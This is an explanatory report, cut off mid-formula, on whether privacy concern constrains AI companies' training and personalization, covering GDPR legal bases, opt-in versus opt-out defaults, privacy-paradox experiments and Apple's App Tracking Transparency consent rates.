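# Does public concern about privacy constrain AI training and personalization?

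## What would it mean for privacy concern to constrain an AI company?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous collections of text. Much of that text is about real people. Companies collect it from public websites and from users' conversations with the assistants. Many assistants now also store notes about each user, or read the user's email and calendar, to tailor their answers. Many people say they do not want companies to use their data in these ways, yet the use of assistants keeps growing.

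Whether the objection changes what companies do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between training and personalization. Training means using a body of data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the data affects the answers everyone gets. Personalization means using data about one user to adapt the answers, or the advertising around them, to that user. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names, phone numbers, and even forum posts under a nickname if someone could trace them to their writer.

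One person's refusal to share data affects personalization more than training, which only needs data from enough people. A model that learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of people barely changes when one of them withholds a blog. An assistant that plans a user's meals depends on that user's cooperation, because it cannot allow for an allergy the user doesn't mention.

### The kinds of data

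Web scraping, the automated copying of publicly available pages, supplies training data. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national privacy regulators, lists news outlets, social media, discussion forums and personal blogs among the usual sources. It notes that people whose data is scraped often do not know about it.

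Social-media posts can also reach a model through scraping, but the platform that hosts them doesn't need to scrape them. It already holds them as first-party data, which is data a company collects from its own users. (Third-party data comes from other companies' sites and apps.) The platform can use the posts both to train a model and to personalize the advertisements or answers each user sees.

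Chats with an assistant are also used for both training and personalization. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its products for individuals unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out later clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may still be used for training.

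Under an opt-out rule like this one, the company uses the data unless the person objects. Under an opt-in rule, it uses the data only if the person agrees. The two would give the same result if everybody acted on a settled preference, but the default applies to anyone who never opens the settings page. For training, OpenAI uses an opt-out rule for individuals and an opt-in rule for business customers.

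To personalize responses, a memory feature stores facts or past chats and supplies them to the model in later conversations with the same user. A user can delete a stored memory, but removing one person's sentences from a trained model's parameters is much harder. OpenAI offers a temporary chat that doesn't use or create memories and isn't used for training.

Whether AI companies train on data from connected email, calendar and file accounts depends on the company. OpenAI may use data from a connected Gmail or Google Calendar account to personalize ChatGPT through memory, but does not train its general models on data taken directly from the account. It may still train on text the user pastes into a chat, conversations the user submits as feedback, and anything from the account that ChatGPT repeats in its response. Switching off training excludes the pasted text and the repeated account data,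 but not the conversations submitted as feedback. Google tells users of the personalized version of its AI search not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information they "wouldn't want to be used for training generative AI models". If a user connects an account to get better restaurant tips near a hotel, the resulting interactions may help to train a model for everyone, after Google has taken steps to reduce the personal information in them.

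### How concern could reach a company

Users can act on their own by closing an account or never opening one, turning off training or memory, or not asking an assistant medical questions. These choices have the most effect on memories and connected accounts, which a company gets only with the user's help. They have very little effect on scraped pages, because a person who does not know that a company copied an old forum post cannot withdraw it and has no account to close. The forum's owner can do more, by using a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of the site's pages.

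Legislators and regulators can forbid a use of data, or make it slower and more expensive. Public concern influences them indirectly, through elections, complaints and campaign groups, and a law can predate the technology it constrains. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT appeared. Its effects on AI companies therefore come largely from older worries about advertising and data brokers, and it also protects people who never worried about privacy. A legal constraint on AI is therefore weak evidence that people today care about AI training.

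Companies can also change their plans because they expect users to leave or a regulator to step in. This route is the hardest to observe, because a product team may drop a feature after meeting with its lawyers, without any fine or wave of deleted accounts. OpenAI's rule against training on business customers' data by default is probably a visible case, at least in part. Firms would hesitate to put confidential documents into a product that trained on them by default, so OpenAI had good reason to adopt the rule before they refused.

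### Six margins

Privacy concern constrains an AI company when it makes the company act differently than it would have if nobody had minded. Careful handling of personal information does not by itself show that this happened. OpenAI, for example, takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Privacy law or fear of bad publicity may explain that, but a model that recites strangers' phone numbers is also a poor product, so the company might have filtered them out even if nobody had minded.

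The difference can appear on six margins, all of them measurable at least in principle.

| Margin | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How much data | The share of users, pages or records missing from what the company would have used |
| When | The time between the planned start and the actual one |
| Where | The countries where the company holds back a product, or whose residents' data it leaves out |
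| On what terms | Notices, consent requests, opt-outs or deletion periods the company would not otherwise have offered |
| At what cost | Extra spending on lawyers, engineers, licences and fines, and revenue forgone |
| With what loss of quality | The fall in a model's test scores, or in the usefulness of personalized answers, against the same system with the full data |

Privacy concern can affect a company in one way without affecting it in another. For example, if a tenth of users opt out of training and the rest write about much the same things, the company loses data, but its models may not get detectably worse.

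Suppose a company announces that it will start training on its European users' posts in June. After a regulator raises questions, the company waits eleven months, sends out clearer notices with a simpler objection form, and then starts. Meta similarly paused its European training in June 2024 and went ahead in May 2025. Privacy concern constrained the hypothetical company, even though it did not prevent the training. The company started most of a year late, paid some legal fees, changed the terms, and excluded the posts of users who objected.

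In that example, the company's own announcement shows what it would otherwise have done, but researchers usually have to estimate this. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022), a review of the economic literature on the GDPR, describes the standard method, difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average page had 20 trackers on both European and American websites before May 2018, and that afterward it had 15 on European sites and 18 on American ones. The estimated effect of the GDPR is (15 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −3 trackers per page.

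The law may also affect the group treated as unaffected. International firms sometimes apply their European compliance worldwide because it is cheaper to treat all data alike. If the American sites in the example made their cut for that reason, the true effect was −5 and the method underestimated it by two fifths. Johnson adds that firms that complied before the deadline can shrink the estimate further, and that the GDPR may remove the individual-level data researchers would use to measure its effect. Comparisons between AI products in Europe and America have the first problem too, because a company that softens a feature everywhere in response to European law will look unconstrained.

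### The rules of the GDPR

The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so an AI company in California with European users has to comply.

Any company that processes personal data, which includes collecting and storing it, needs a legal basis. The law lists six, and Johnson considers three relevant to most firms: consent, the performance of a contract, and legitimate interest. For example, an online shop can rely on its contract with a customer to use their address for delivery. No basis ranks above the others, as the EDPB (2024) restated in an opinion on AI models, and the company is responsible for identifying the right one.

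Consent is the opt-in basis. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must take some affirmative step, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is close to impossible to get for scraping, since the scraper has no relationship with the people in the data and no practical way to ask them. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the 2026 guidelines as effectively ruling out consent as a basis for scraping.

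That leaves legitimate interest, which permits a use without consent if the company passes a three-part test. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB's draft guidelines, whose public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, show what each part could require of a scraper. According to Slaughter and May, a developer who cannot yet say what a general-purpose model will be for should at least state the objective behind it, such as commercial development or scientific research. For the necessity part, the developer should narrow the collection and consider synthetic or pseudonymised data. The balancing depends partly on what people could expect, and users of a site that blocks scrapers have reason to expect that nobody will copy their posts.

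People have a right to object when a company uses their data on this basis. Companies often offer this as an opt-out, but the GDPR right is narrower than a free choice. The person must object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. If the person objects to direct marketing, however, the company must always stop, including any profiling for that marketing. So where advertising based on chats counts as direct marketing, users have a stronger right to object to the advertising than to the training.

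This part of the law may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a basis for developing and running AI. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers often rely on this basis already, though whether the law allows this is disputed, and that the balancing test and the right to object would both remain. The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes are not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

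Two further principles apply whatever the legal basis. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. If a user connects a calendar so that an assistant can find a free afternoon, training a general model on that calendar is a different purpose, which needs either consent or an argument that the two are compatible. Data minimization requires the data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Both principles are hard to reconcile with a model meant for any task, and with a memory that keeps details in case they prove useful.

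The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion. Most fines are far below the maximum. Johnson counted 1,279 public fines by September 2022, worth €2 billion in total. The majority were for €10,000 or less, although the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Regulators can also ban a use of data, temporarily or permanently, which may be a more serious threat than a fine to an AI company in a hurry to launch.

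When a company operates across several EU countries, the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead. Ireland's authority leads for many of the largest American technology companies because they have their headquarters in Dublin (Euronews, 2024). Johnson points out that firms may prefer to settle where they think the regulator is weak. Ireland's record on fines does not quite support that suspicion, since by September 2022 it had imposed €649 million, more than any country except Luxembourg. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, and any national authority can act against it within that authority's own country.

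California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, took effect in January 2020 and does not require a company to have a legal basis before it collects personal data. Residents can see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or its sharing for advertising across sites, but they have no general right to stop the company that runs an AI assistant from training on their chats. Unlike the GDPR, the act also largely exempts information that people have made public themselves.

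## Do people who say they value privacy act on it?

Public concern about privacy affects a company most directly through users' own choices. Researchers have studied those choices since the early 2000s, and many report that people say privacy matters to them but give away personal data for little or nothing, a gap usually called the privacy paradox. Most of the evidence comes from payment apps, gift cards and online shops rather than AI assistants, but it is relevant to AI assistants too. If stated concern does not predict sharing, an AI company can expect plenty of data even from users who tell pollsters they are worried.

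### Pizza, list order and a reassuring message

In the fall of 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin. Of these, 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet to hold the money. The club wanted to spread Bitcoin on campus, but signing up also involved several privacy choices. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) used random variations in the sign-up process to see what influenced those choices.

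Before choosing a wallet, students rated how much it mattered whether their peers, the wallet provider and the government could track their transactions. The researchers classed 38% as wanting a high degree of privacy from peers, 55% from the provider and 42% from the government.

The sign-up form asked every student to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. A random half also saw a second question, which offered a free pizza to share with three friends if the student listed them. The researchers assumed that students who entered only invalid email addresses were protecting their friends' privacy. Among students who saw both questions, 5.3% entered only invalid addresses when no pizza was offered, and 2.5% did so when it was. Students who had rated privacy highly responded to the offer much as the others did.

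The comparison is weaker than that percentage suggests. The same students answered two differently worded questions, and the second always came with an offer of pizza. A student with no interest in friends' Bitcoin addresses might type nonsense into the first form for reasons unrelated to privacy. Few students gave only invalid addresses before the pizza was offered, so the offer had little protective behavior to reduce.

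The order of the four wallets students chose from gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers randomized it directly. Bank-like wallets keep individual transactions off Bitcoin's public ledger but show them to the provider, and possibly to the government. Electrum, an open-source wallet, needs no intermediary and is harder for the government to track, but it records every transaction publicly under a pseudonym. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students picked it, compared with 65% when it was listed lower. For Electrum, the shares were 12% and 8%.

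Athey and colleagues then looked at each kind of privacy separately. When a wallet that best protected privacy from the public was listed first, 77.8% of students chose such a wallet, and the share was 13 points lower when no such wallet was first. The same comparison showed a drop of 13.2 points from 28.7% for privacy from the provider, and of 3.8 points from 12% for privacy from the government. Students who had said they cared about a particular kind of privacy were no more likely to choose the wallet that offered it, and the list order affected them about as much as it affected other students, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Some of the mismatch between what students said and what they chose was also unavoidable, because no wallet hid transactions from both the public and the provider.

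Half of the students saw a table of each wallet's strengths and weaknesses. The table reduced the effect of the wallets' order more than the researchers' summary implies, but did not remove it. For privacy from the public and from the provider, the order effect was about 18 points without the table and about 8 points with it. The 2026 version of *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, by Athey, Catalini and colleagues, concludes that more information does not make people follow their stated preferences. That can be true even if the table made students less likely to choose the first wallet.

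The last variation was a message about PGP, an encryption program. All students could use it when sending their wallet address to the organizers, and half read an extra passage about how it keeps out "prying eyes". PGP did not make their later transactions more private, but students who read the passage took fewer precautions afterward. Only 1.2% of them used a mixing service, which pools transactions to hide who paid whom, compared with 2.3% of the other students. Among users of bank-like wallets, 84.9% of those who read the passage avoided linking the wallet to a bank account, compared with 88.2% of those who didn't, and 65.6% withheld their phone number or address, compared with 69.2%. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level and the third is not significant even at that level, so chance could explain all of them.

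More than half of the students (55%) tried to add PGP encryption, and about half of those gave up and took the easier route. People who cared nothing for security or privacy would have been unlikely to try. Athey and colleagues accept that their results support two opposite policies. People may need more protection because trivial things divert them from what they want, or their behavior may be a better guide to what they want than survey answers, which take no effort to give.

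### Worried users who share as much as anyone

The MIT students chose among products most of them had never used. Alipay, a payment app with more than 900 million active users in China, hosts over two million mini-programs, which are small apps from other companies for things like renting a bike or ordering food. To use one, a person must first agree to share the data it requests, which may be only a nickname or may include a national ID number and credit score.

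*Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) matched Alipay users' answers to a July 2020 survey with the company's records of their behavior. The main sample is 10,875 people who had used mini-programs. Of these, 46% said they were very concerned about negative effects from sharing data with mini-programs, 39% were concerned and 15% were not concerned. The table gives averages per user for the 13 months up to the survey and the 17 months after it. The acceptance rates are the average number of authorizations divided by the average number of first visits, when the request for data appears.

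| Stated concern | First visits, before / after | Authorizations, before / after | Acceptance rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 14.3 / 27.8 | 11.2 / 22.5 | 78% / 81% |
| Concerned | 15.5 / 32.8 | 11.5 / 24.6 | 74% / 75% |
| Very concerned | 16.3 / 33.4 | 11.3 / 23.8 | 69% / 71% |

Before the survey, Alipay users who worried about privacy authorized as many mini-programs as unworried users did, and afterward they authorized slightly more. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation of the privacy paradox, but very concerned users turned down about 30% of the requests they met, compared with about 20% for unconcerned users. They shared with as many companies because they tried more mini-programs. Some refusals may only mean that a person lost interest in the app, but worried users were also more likely to cancel permissions they had already given and to change Alipay's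 default privacy settings.

The researchers' explanation is that people who worry more also want digital services more. In their model, a user agrees to share when the benefit exceeds the privacy cost:

(b_user + b_program) − (c_user + c_program) > 0, apart from random variation.

If heavy users get a lot out of such services (a high b_user) and also have more data at stake (a high c_user), the two offset each other and concern no longer predicts sharing. Consistent with this, users who were worried about privacy also used their authorized mini-programs more often. An earlier version of *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggested that using these services may even increase concern.

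The survey reached unusually active users. Alipay sent it to 2.5 million people, and 14,250 finished it, fewer than 1%. People also could not use a mini-program if they refused its request. Refusing is easier with an AI assistant that still works when training is switched off.

Lack of money or technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap either. Barth, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *Putting the Privacy Paradox to the Test*, gave technically skilled students enough money to buy a paid smartphone app. The students still gave little weight to privacy when choosing which app to download, and cared more about functionality, design and cost.

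### People who dismiss privacy and protect it anyway

People who play down privacy concerns can also object when their own information is collected. In 2009, after Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia gave a speech that seemed to belittle online privacy concerns, a law professor had students compile a dossier on him from the internet. It contained his home address and his wife's personal email address, and Scalia called the exercise an example of "abominably poor judgment".

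Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, looked in American online samples for people who dismiss privacy but still protect it. They asked 60 people how they protected their privacy, online and off, and compiled a list of 77 behaviors. They then showed 255 other people ten behaviors each, drawn at random. On average, this second group had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, 73 of them answered general questions about privacy. Only 1% agreed that privacy was not important to them, but 23% said their life was an open book and 21% did not mind others knowing what they were doing. Most expressed some dismissive view but had also acted to protect their privacy.

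That majority partly reflects a low threshold, since one dismissive answer among 25 statements, such as not worrying about identity theft, was enough to qualify. Participants also gave privacy as their main reason for only 30% of the behaviors. Someone might clear their browser history to free up disk space, for example. When the researchers asked 49 people follow-up questions, some said they did not see their behavior as privacy protection, and others had particular views about when concern was warranted.

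People may also report less concern about privacy because they are already protected. A person who has installed a tracker blocker may truthfully say that trackers do not bother them. A survey would count that person as indifferent, although the indifference depends on the blocker.

### Why money valuations disagree

Economists often try to measure how much money privacy is worth to people. They can ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to gain protection, or willingness to accept, the least a person would take to lose it. The two amounts should be close when the sums are small, but for privacy they are far apart.

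The best-known comparison is a gift-card experiment that Acquisti, John and Loewenstein published in 2013. Cofone (2026) reports its main numbers in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. The researchers gave shoppers at a mall a Visa gift card, worth either $10 or $12, for completing a short survey. The $12 card offered less privacy because the researchers would link purchases on it to the shopper's name. Among people who had a free choice, 57.8% took the $12 card when the $10 card was listed first, and 73.3% took it when the $12 card was listed first. The share willing to give up $2 for privacy was therefore 42% or 27%, depending on which card was listed first.

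On average, people wanted 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. The typical ratio for other goods is 2.92. In a related survey by McDonald and Cranor, most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on their behavior, while most people in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. A company would therefore conclude that privacy was worth less than a dollar to most people if it saw only the first group, and more if it saw only the second.

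People ask for more money to give up privacy than they would pay to gain it, partly because they usually resist a loss more than they pursue an equal gain. A shopper who already has an anonymous card would lose privacy by switching to a traceable one, while a shopper with a traceable card would have to pay to gain it. Privacy also lacks a familiar market price. Hardly anybody has bought a year without tracking, so people rely on the wording of the question, the order of the options and their sense of who owns the data. Asking people what they would pay also treats the company as the owner, and some may reject that by refusing to pay on principle.

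Visibility also affects how much people will pay for privacy. In one shopping experiment that Cofone reviews, people bought from the cheaper of two otherwise identical shops even when it asked for more sensitive data, and had no preference when the prices were equal. In another, where shoppers could easily see how well each shop protected privacy, they paid extra for better protection. Neither experiment measures what people would pay for privacy in general, so neither is a sound basis for predicting what they would pay for a more private AI assistant.

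### Is the paradox a myth?

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) argues that people's behavior does not show how much they value privacy. Studies of the privacy paradox observe decisions about particular data, with a particular recipient and risk, while surveys mostly ask about privacy in general. A person can value privacy highly and still judge that giving a coffee shop an email address is safe, just as a person who values their health may eat a slice of cake. One such decision does not reveal how much they value privacy overall or contradict what they told the survey. It therefore does not follow that people do not care about privacy and so need less regulation.

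Solove argues that nobody can manage their privacy across hundreds of companies, however clear each notice is. He wants the law to regulate how companies use, store and pass on data instead of giving people more decisions to make.

General attitudes predict behavior poorly, so the best test compares behavior with specific attitudes. Chen and colleagues found that 93% of their respondents were very concerned about privacy in digital services generally, twice the share who were very concerned about mini-programs. But even when they compared concern about mini-programs with authorizations of those mini-programs, they found no sign that worried users authorized fewer. The MIT study also measured specific attitudes, because the students had rated the kinds of tracking that their choice of wallet affected. Colnago and colleagues list several other studies in which people's specific attitudes, or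 even their stated intentions, did not match their behavior. They add that part of the dispute is about the word "paradox". Solove takes it to mean a real contradiction, while others use it for any gap that looks like one, even if the gap can be explained.

This reply refutes the claim that researchers have merely compared two different things, but it doesn't refute Solove's point about value. A very worried Alipay user who shares an ID number to rent a bike may value privacy highly but value getting home more. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, still used the Alipay result to argue against regulation, citing it against the assumption that consumers value privacy above all else. But few people value anything above all else, and Chen and colleagues themselves call stronger privacy protection vital, because growing concern could eventually limit how much people share.

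### Uncertainty about future harm

A common explanation for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do is temptation. The reward for sharing comes at once and any harm comes later, so people share against their own long-term wishes. Cofone argues that people who cannot know the risk would behave in much the same way even without a failure of self-control.

Suppose someone can have $100 now or a firm's promise of $150 in a year. The firm is equally likely to be completely safe or shaky, and a shaky firm has a 90% chance of going bankrupt within a year. The promise is worth 150 × (1 + 0.1) / 2 = $82.50 on average, so the person takes the $100. Now suppose the same firm owes both payments, and both come three months later. A shaky firm has about a 56% chance of surviving three months and a 6% chance of surviving fifteen. The $100 is then worth about $78 and the $150 about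 $79, so the person prefers to wait. This is the same reversal seen when people give in to temptation, but here the only cause is that the person does not know whether the firm is safe.

People often do not know what a company will do with their personal data, who else will get it or what harm could follow. Cofone calls this structural uncertainty. If it leads people to share data, their sharing is weak evidence of how much they value privacy. But uncertainty about a harm could instead make people more careful, and many people do avoid risks they cannot judge. Cofone's account works only if people also give less weight to a vague future harm than to a definite inconvenience today.

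To distinguish between the two explanations, Cofone ran an online experiment with 357 Americans. After a short survey about coffee, they could take a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researcher publish their name and favorite drink on a website. They could also wait a week, get more information about the website and then decide. Everyone received the voucher at the same time, regardless of when they chose. People who fear temptation should want to commit to the $5 voucher early, while people who lack information should want to wait. One group could choose immediately or wait without losing any money. In a second group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1, and in a third, choosing immediately reduced it by $1.

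| Group | Private voucher now | Disclosure now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting free (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing now costs $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment. When waiting cost $1, 14.4% still waited, whereas only 10% paid $1 to lock in the private voucher. Charging $1 to choose immediately raised the share who waited by 39 points, which was highly significant, while charging $1 to wait lowered it by 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

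Cofone's conclusion is much firmer than these results justify. The 14.4% and the 10% are 17 and 12 people. The jump to 60.8% has a simpler explanation, since people in that group got an extra dollar for waiting and may have wanted the dollar more than the information. The share who waited also had far more room to rise from 21.8% than to fall. The biggest problem for the theory is that 78% of the first group decided immediately, although waiting cost them nothing and would have brought more information. Cofone suggests that they wanted to get it over with, which is plausible but would mean that the inconvenience of waiting drove their choice. The sums are also in some doubt, because the emails in the appendix offer the first group $6 and $9 vouchers.

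Cofone's experiment provides modest evidence against temptation as an explanation for the privacy paradox, the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behavior, since few participants paid to restrict their own later choices. It cannot show that uncertainty explains the paradox, because Cofone did not ask participants how much they valued privacy and chose information too harmless to worry most people.

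### Four explanations and what they predict

A worried person may click "agree" today because of friction, uncertainty, resignation or the low value they place on privacy. These causes would lead to different behavior if conditions changed.

| Explanation | If sharing becomes riskier | If refusing becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Low value: people do not care much | Little change unless the harm is large and obvious | Little change |
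| Friction: people care, but protection takes effort | Little change while refusing takes as much effort as before | Many more refusals, especially among worried people |
| Uncertainty: people cannot judge the harm | Less sharing once people learn of the risk, no change if it stays hidden | Some more refusals, and more still if people also get useful information |
| Resignation: people think refusal is pointless | Little change, even if people learn of the risk | Little change unless people believe that refusing works |

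Nearly all of the evidence fits the view that most people care about privacy, but not enough to forgo a useful service. *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* (Acquisti, 2023) traces a stronger view in economics, that privacy has little value, to Richard Posner, who wrote in 1981 that the appropriate weight for private information "will often be slight". Taken literally, the stronger view underestimates how much people value privacy, since between a quarter and two fifths of people in the gift-card and voucher experiments gave up $2 to protect fairly trivial information.

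Friction is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, because the position of a wallet on a page changed which one students chose. But Athey and colleagues found that moving a private wallet to the top did not help worried students more than others, as it should have if friction were stopping people from getting the privacy they wanted. This suggests that many students, worried or not, simply took the first option. A stronger test is to replace a buried setting with a direct question, as Apple did with its prompt asking iPhone users whether an app may track them.

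The best evidence that uncertainty explains the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do may come from Alipay. In January 2018, an incident at the company made its users much more aware of privacy risks. In a random sample of 100,000 users, Chen and colleagues found that heavy users, who had the most data at stake, were more likely than light users to respond by canceling data sharing. One would expect this if they had cared all along and lacked a reason to act, since resigned users would not have canceled.

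Chen and colleagues also reject resignation as an explanation because their respondents refused 26.5% of all data requests. This shows that people had not given up on keeping data from mini-programs, but a person can turn down a bike-rental app and still think it hopeless to keep anything from Alipay itself, which already has the payment records. Resignation is even more reasonable for scraped training data, because people often have no request to refuse. It may therefore matter more for AI training than these studies suggest, and less for personalization, where a user can decline to connect an email account and see that it stays disconnected.

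The evidence is fairly clear that, under ordinary conditions, a person's stated concern about privacy poorly predicts how much data they will share in total, and that small changes in effort or presentation can matter more. It doesn't show what people would choose if they understood the consequences and could refuse without effort or loss. None of these experiments varied how dangerous sharing was while keeping refusal equally easy, so they can't distinguish a weak preference for privacy from a strong one that people cannot act on. The stakes were also low. People who reveal their favorite coffee for $2 might still refuse to share a year of chatbot conversations, which would reveal far more about them.

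## How much depends on the way people are asked?

In the MIT experiment, moving a wallet to the top of a list changed students' choices by about 13 percentage points. Defaults and prompts in advertising have had much larger effects. The clearest case is the iPhone, where people had to look for a setting until Apple replaced it with a direct question in April 2021.

### A refusal people had to look for

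In 2010 the American advertising industry launched AdChoices, a self-regulation program. An icon on an ad links to a website where people can opt out of behavioral advertising, which uses their past browsing to decide what to show them. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) used transactions from an ad exchange (a marketplace for advertising space) to measure how many people had opted out. Only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) came from people who had. The share of people who opted out may differ a little, since some people see more ads than others.

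The people who opted out tended to be more technically sophisticated. This may be because many others never noticed the icon or gave up on the website, though skilled people may also mind tracking more. Ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ads, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending per person. Because so few people opted out, the industry lost only about 0.1% of its revenue.

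Some opt-outs are more popular. Before April 2021, iPhones had a "Limit Ad Tracking" switch in their settings, and adults who had used it accounted for 21% of ad impressions among American adults on Apple devices. The switch was evidently much easier to find and use than a website behind an icon.

### Apple's question

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in an iPhone software update on 26 April 2021. Before tracking a user, an app must now show the prompt "Allow [app] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" The user chooses between "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow Tracking".

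If the user refuses, or the app never asks, Apple withholds the Identifier for Advertisers, a random number it assigns to each device. Suppose someone taps an Instagram ad for running shoes and buys a pair in the shop's own app. The shop used to report the purchase with the phone's identifier, which Meta, Instagram's owner, used to match the purchase to the ad. Meta could then tell the shop that the ad had worked and look for similar buyers. Without the identifier, Meta cannot match purchases to ads this way.

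A refusal does not stop all tracking. A company can still follow people across its own apps, using a separate identifier that Apple provides. Some apps also break Apple's rules by collecting enough technical detail about a phone to recognize it again.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured how tracking changed after Apple introduced a prompt asking users for permission to track them. They used records from a company that buys mobile advertising space, covering about 30 billion impressions a day. Advertisers could track 74% of American impressions on Apple devices on 1 April 2021 and 17% a year later. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, the share was 94% on both dates.

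The 17% is the product of four shares:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Adults accounted for 93% of impressions, and Apple does not let apps track children. Of the adults, 54% had left tracking requests switched on in their phone's settings. Apps had asked 93% of them, and 36% of those asked had agreed. (All these shares count people by the number of ads they see.) The other 46% of adults had blocked all requests at once, more than twice the share who had used the old switch.

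### Why published consent rates disagree

On the same day, the consent rate for American iPhone users was 36% among those who had seen a prompt and 17% when those who had never seen one were included. Companies that sell advertising software usually publish the first kind of rate, which measures how persuasive the prompts are but overstates how many phones advertisers can track.

The published rates have also risen. Adjust, which measures app advertising, found opt-in rates of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. By the first quarter of 2026, its figure was 38% (PPC Land, 2026). A competitor, AppsFlyer, put the worldwide rate at 50% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*. The two companies do not measure the same apps, and rates vary by type of app. In Adjust's 2022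 figures, up to 30% of users agreed in games. Apps can also choose when to ask, such as just after a player reaches a new level.

Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) lists better prompts and messaging as likely contributors to the rise. But the rate can also rise without anyone becoming more willing. Suppose apps ask 100 people and 20 agree, a rate of 20%. If 40 of those who refused then block all requests, apps can ask only 60 people, and the same 20 acceptances give a rate of 33%. Consistent with this, Kraft and colleagues found that where fewer people left requests switched on, apps got a higher opt-in rate from the people they could still ask.

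The size of the effect also varies by country. Across the 19 countries that Kraft and colleagues studied, the trackable share fell by an average of 46 percentage points. The smallest fall was 24 points, in Indonesia, and the American fall of 55 points was larger than most.

### The effect of the wording

Apple also shows personalized ads, in its App Store for example, but it asks for permission in different words. For the first few months of ATT, it did not ask and showed users personalized ads by default. Since September 2021, it has used a prompt that describes the benefits of "personalized ads", does not mention tracking, and makes the button for agreeing more prominent.

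In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two prompts at random and asked which button they would press. They also randomly varied which company appeared to be asking. Half of the participants had first said whether they liked personalized ads. The last two rows of the table apply to that half and are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

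| Share who would accept | Prompt Apple requires of other apps | Prompt Apple uses for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13% | 25% |
| People who like personalized ads | 32% | 62% |
| People who dislike them or don't mind | 7% | 14% |

Apple's prompt for itself roughly doubled acceptance in both groups compared with the prompt for other apps. Baviskar and colleagues report a smaller gap of 15 points for people who like personalized ads, but their coefficients imply 30. Stated preferences also strongly predicted choices, unlike in the MIT study. People who liked personalized ads were more than four times as likely as the other group to accept either prompt, but most would still have refused the one for other apps.

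Some of that refusal came from misunderstanding. The identifier does not give an app access to location, but about 75% of people who saw the tracking prompt thought accepting would reveal their location to the app, compared with 66% of those who saw Apple's own prompt.

The experiment shows that no single consent rate measures how many people want to share their data. It does not show that the tracking prompt is the biased one, because the two prompts describe different uses of data. Someone might reasonably accept personalized ads but object to a company following them across other companies' apps. The answers were also hypothetical, and two of the five researchers work for Meta, which would benefit from a softer prompt.

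### The arithmetic of defaults

Suppose a service has one million users. If the company asks all of them for their data and 25% accept, it gets data from 250,000 of them. If it instead uses everyone's data unless they object, and 5% do, it gets data from 950,000, which is 3.8 times as many, even though the users' opinions are the same.

More generally, let N be the number of users, a the share who accept when asked, and r the share who object when nobody asks. The difference between the two rules is

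N(1 − r) − Na = N(1 − a − r)

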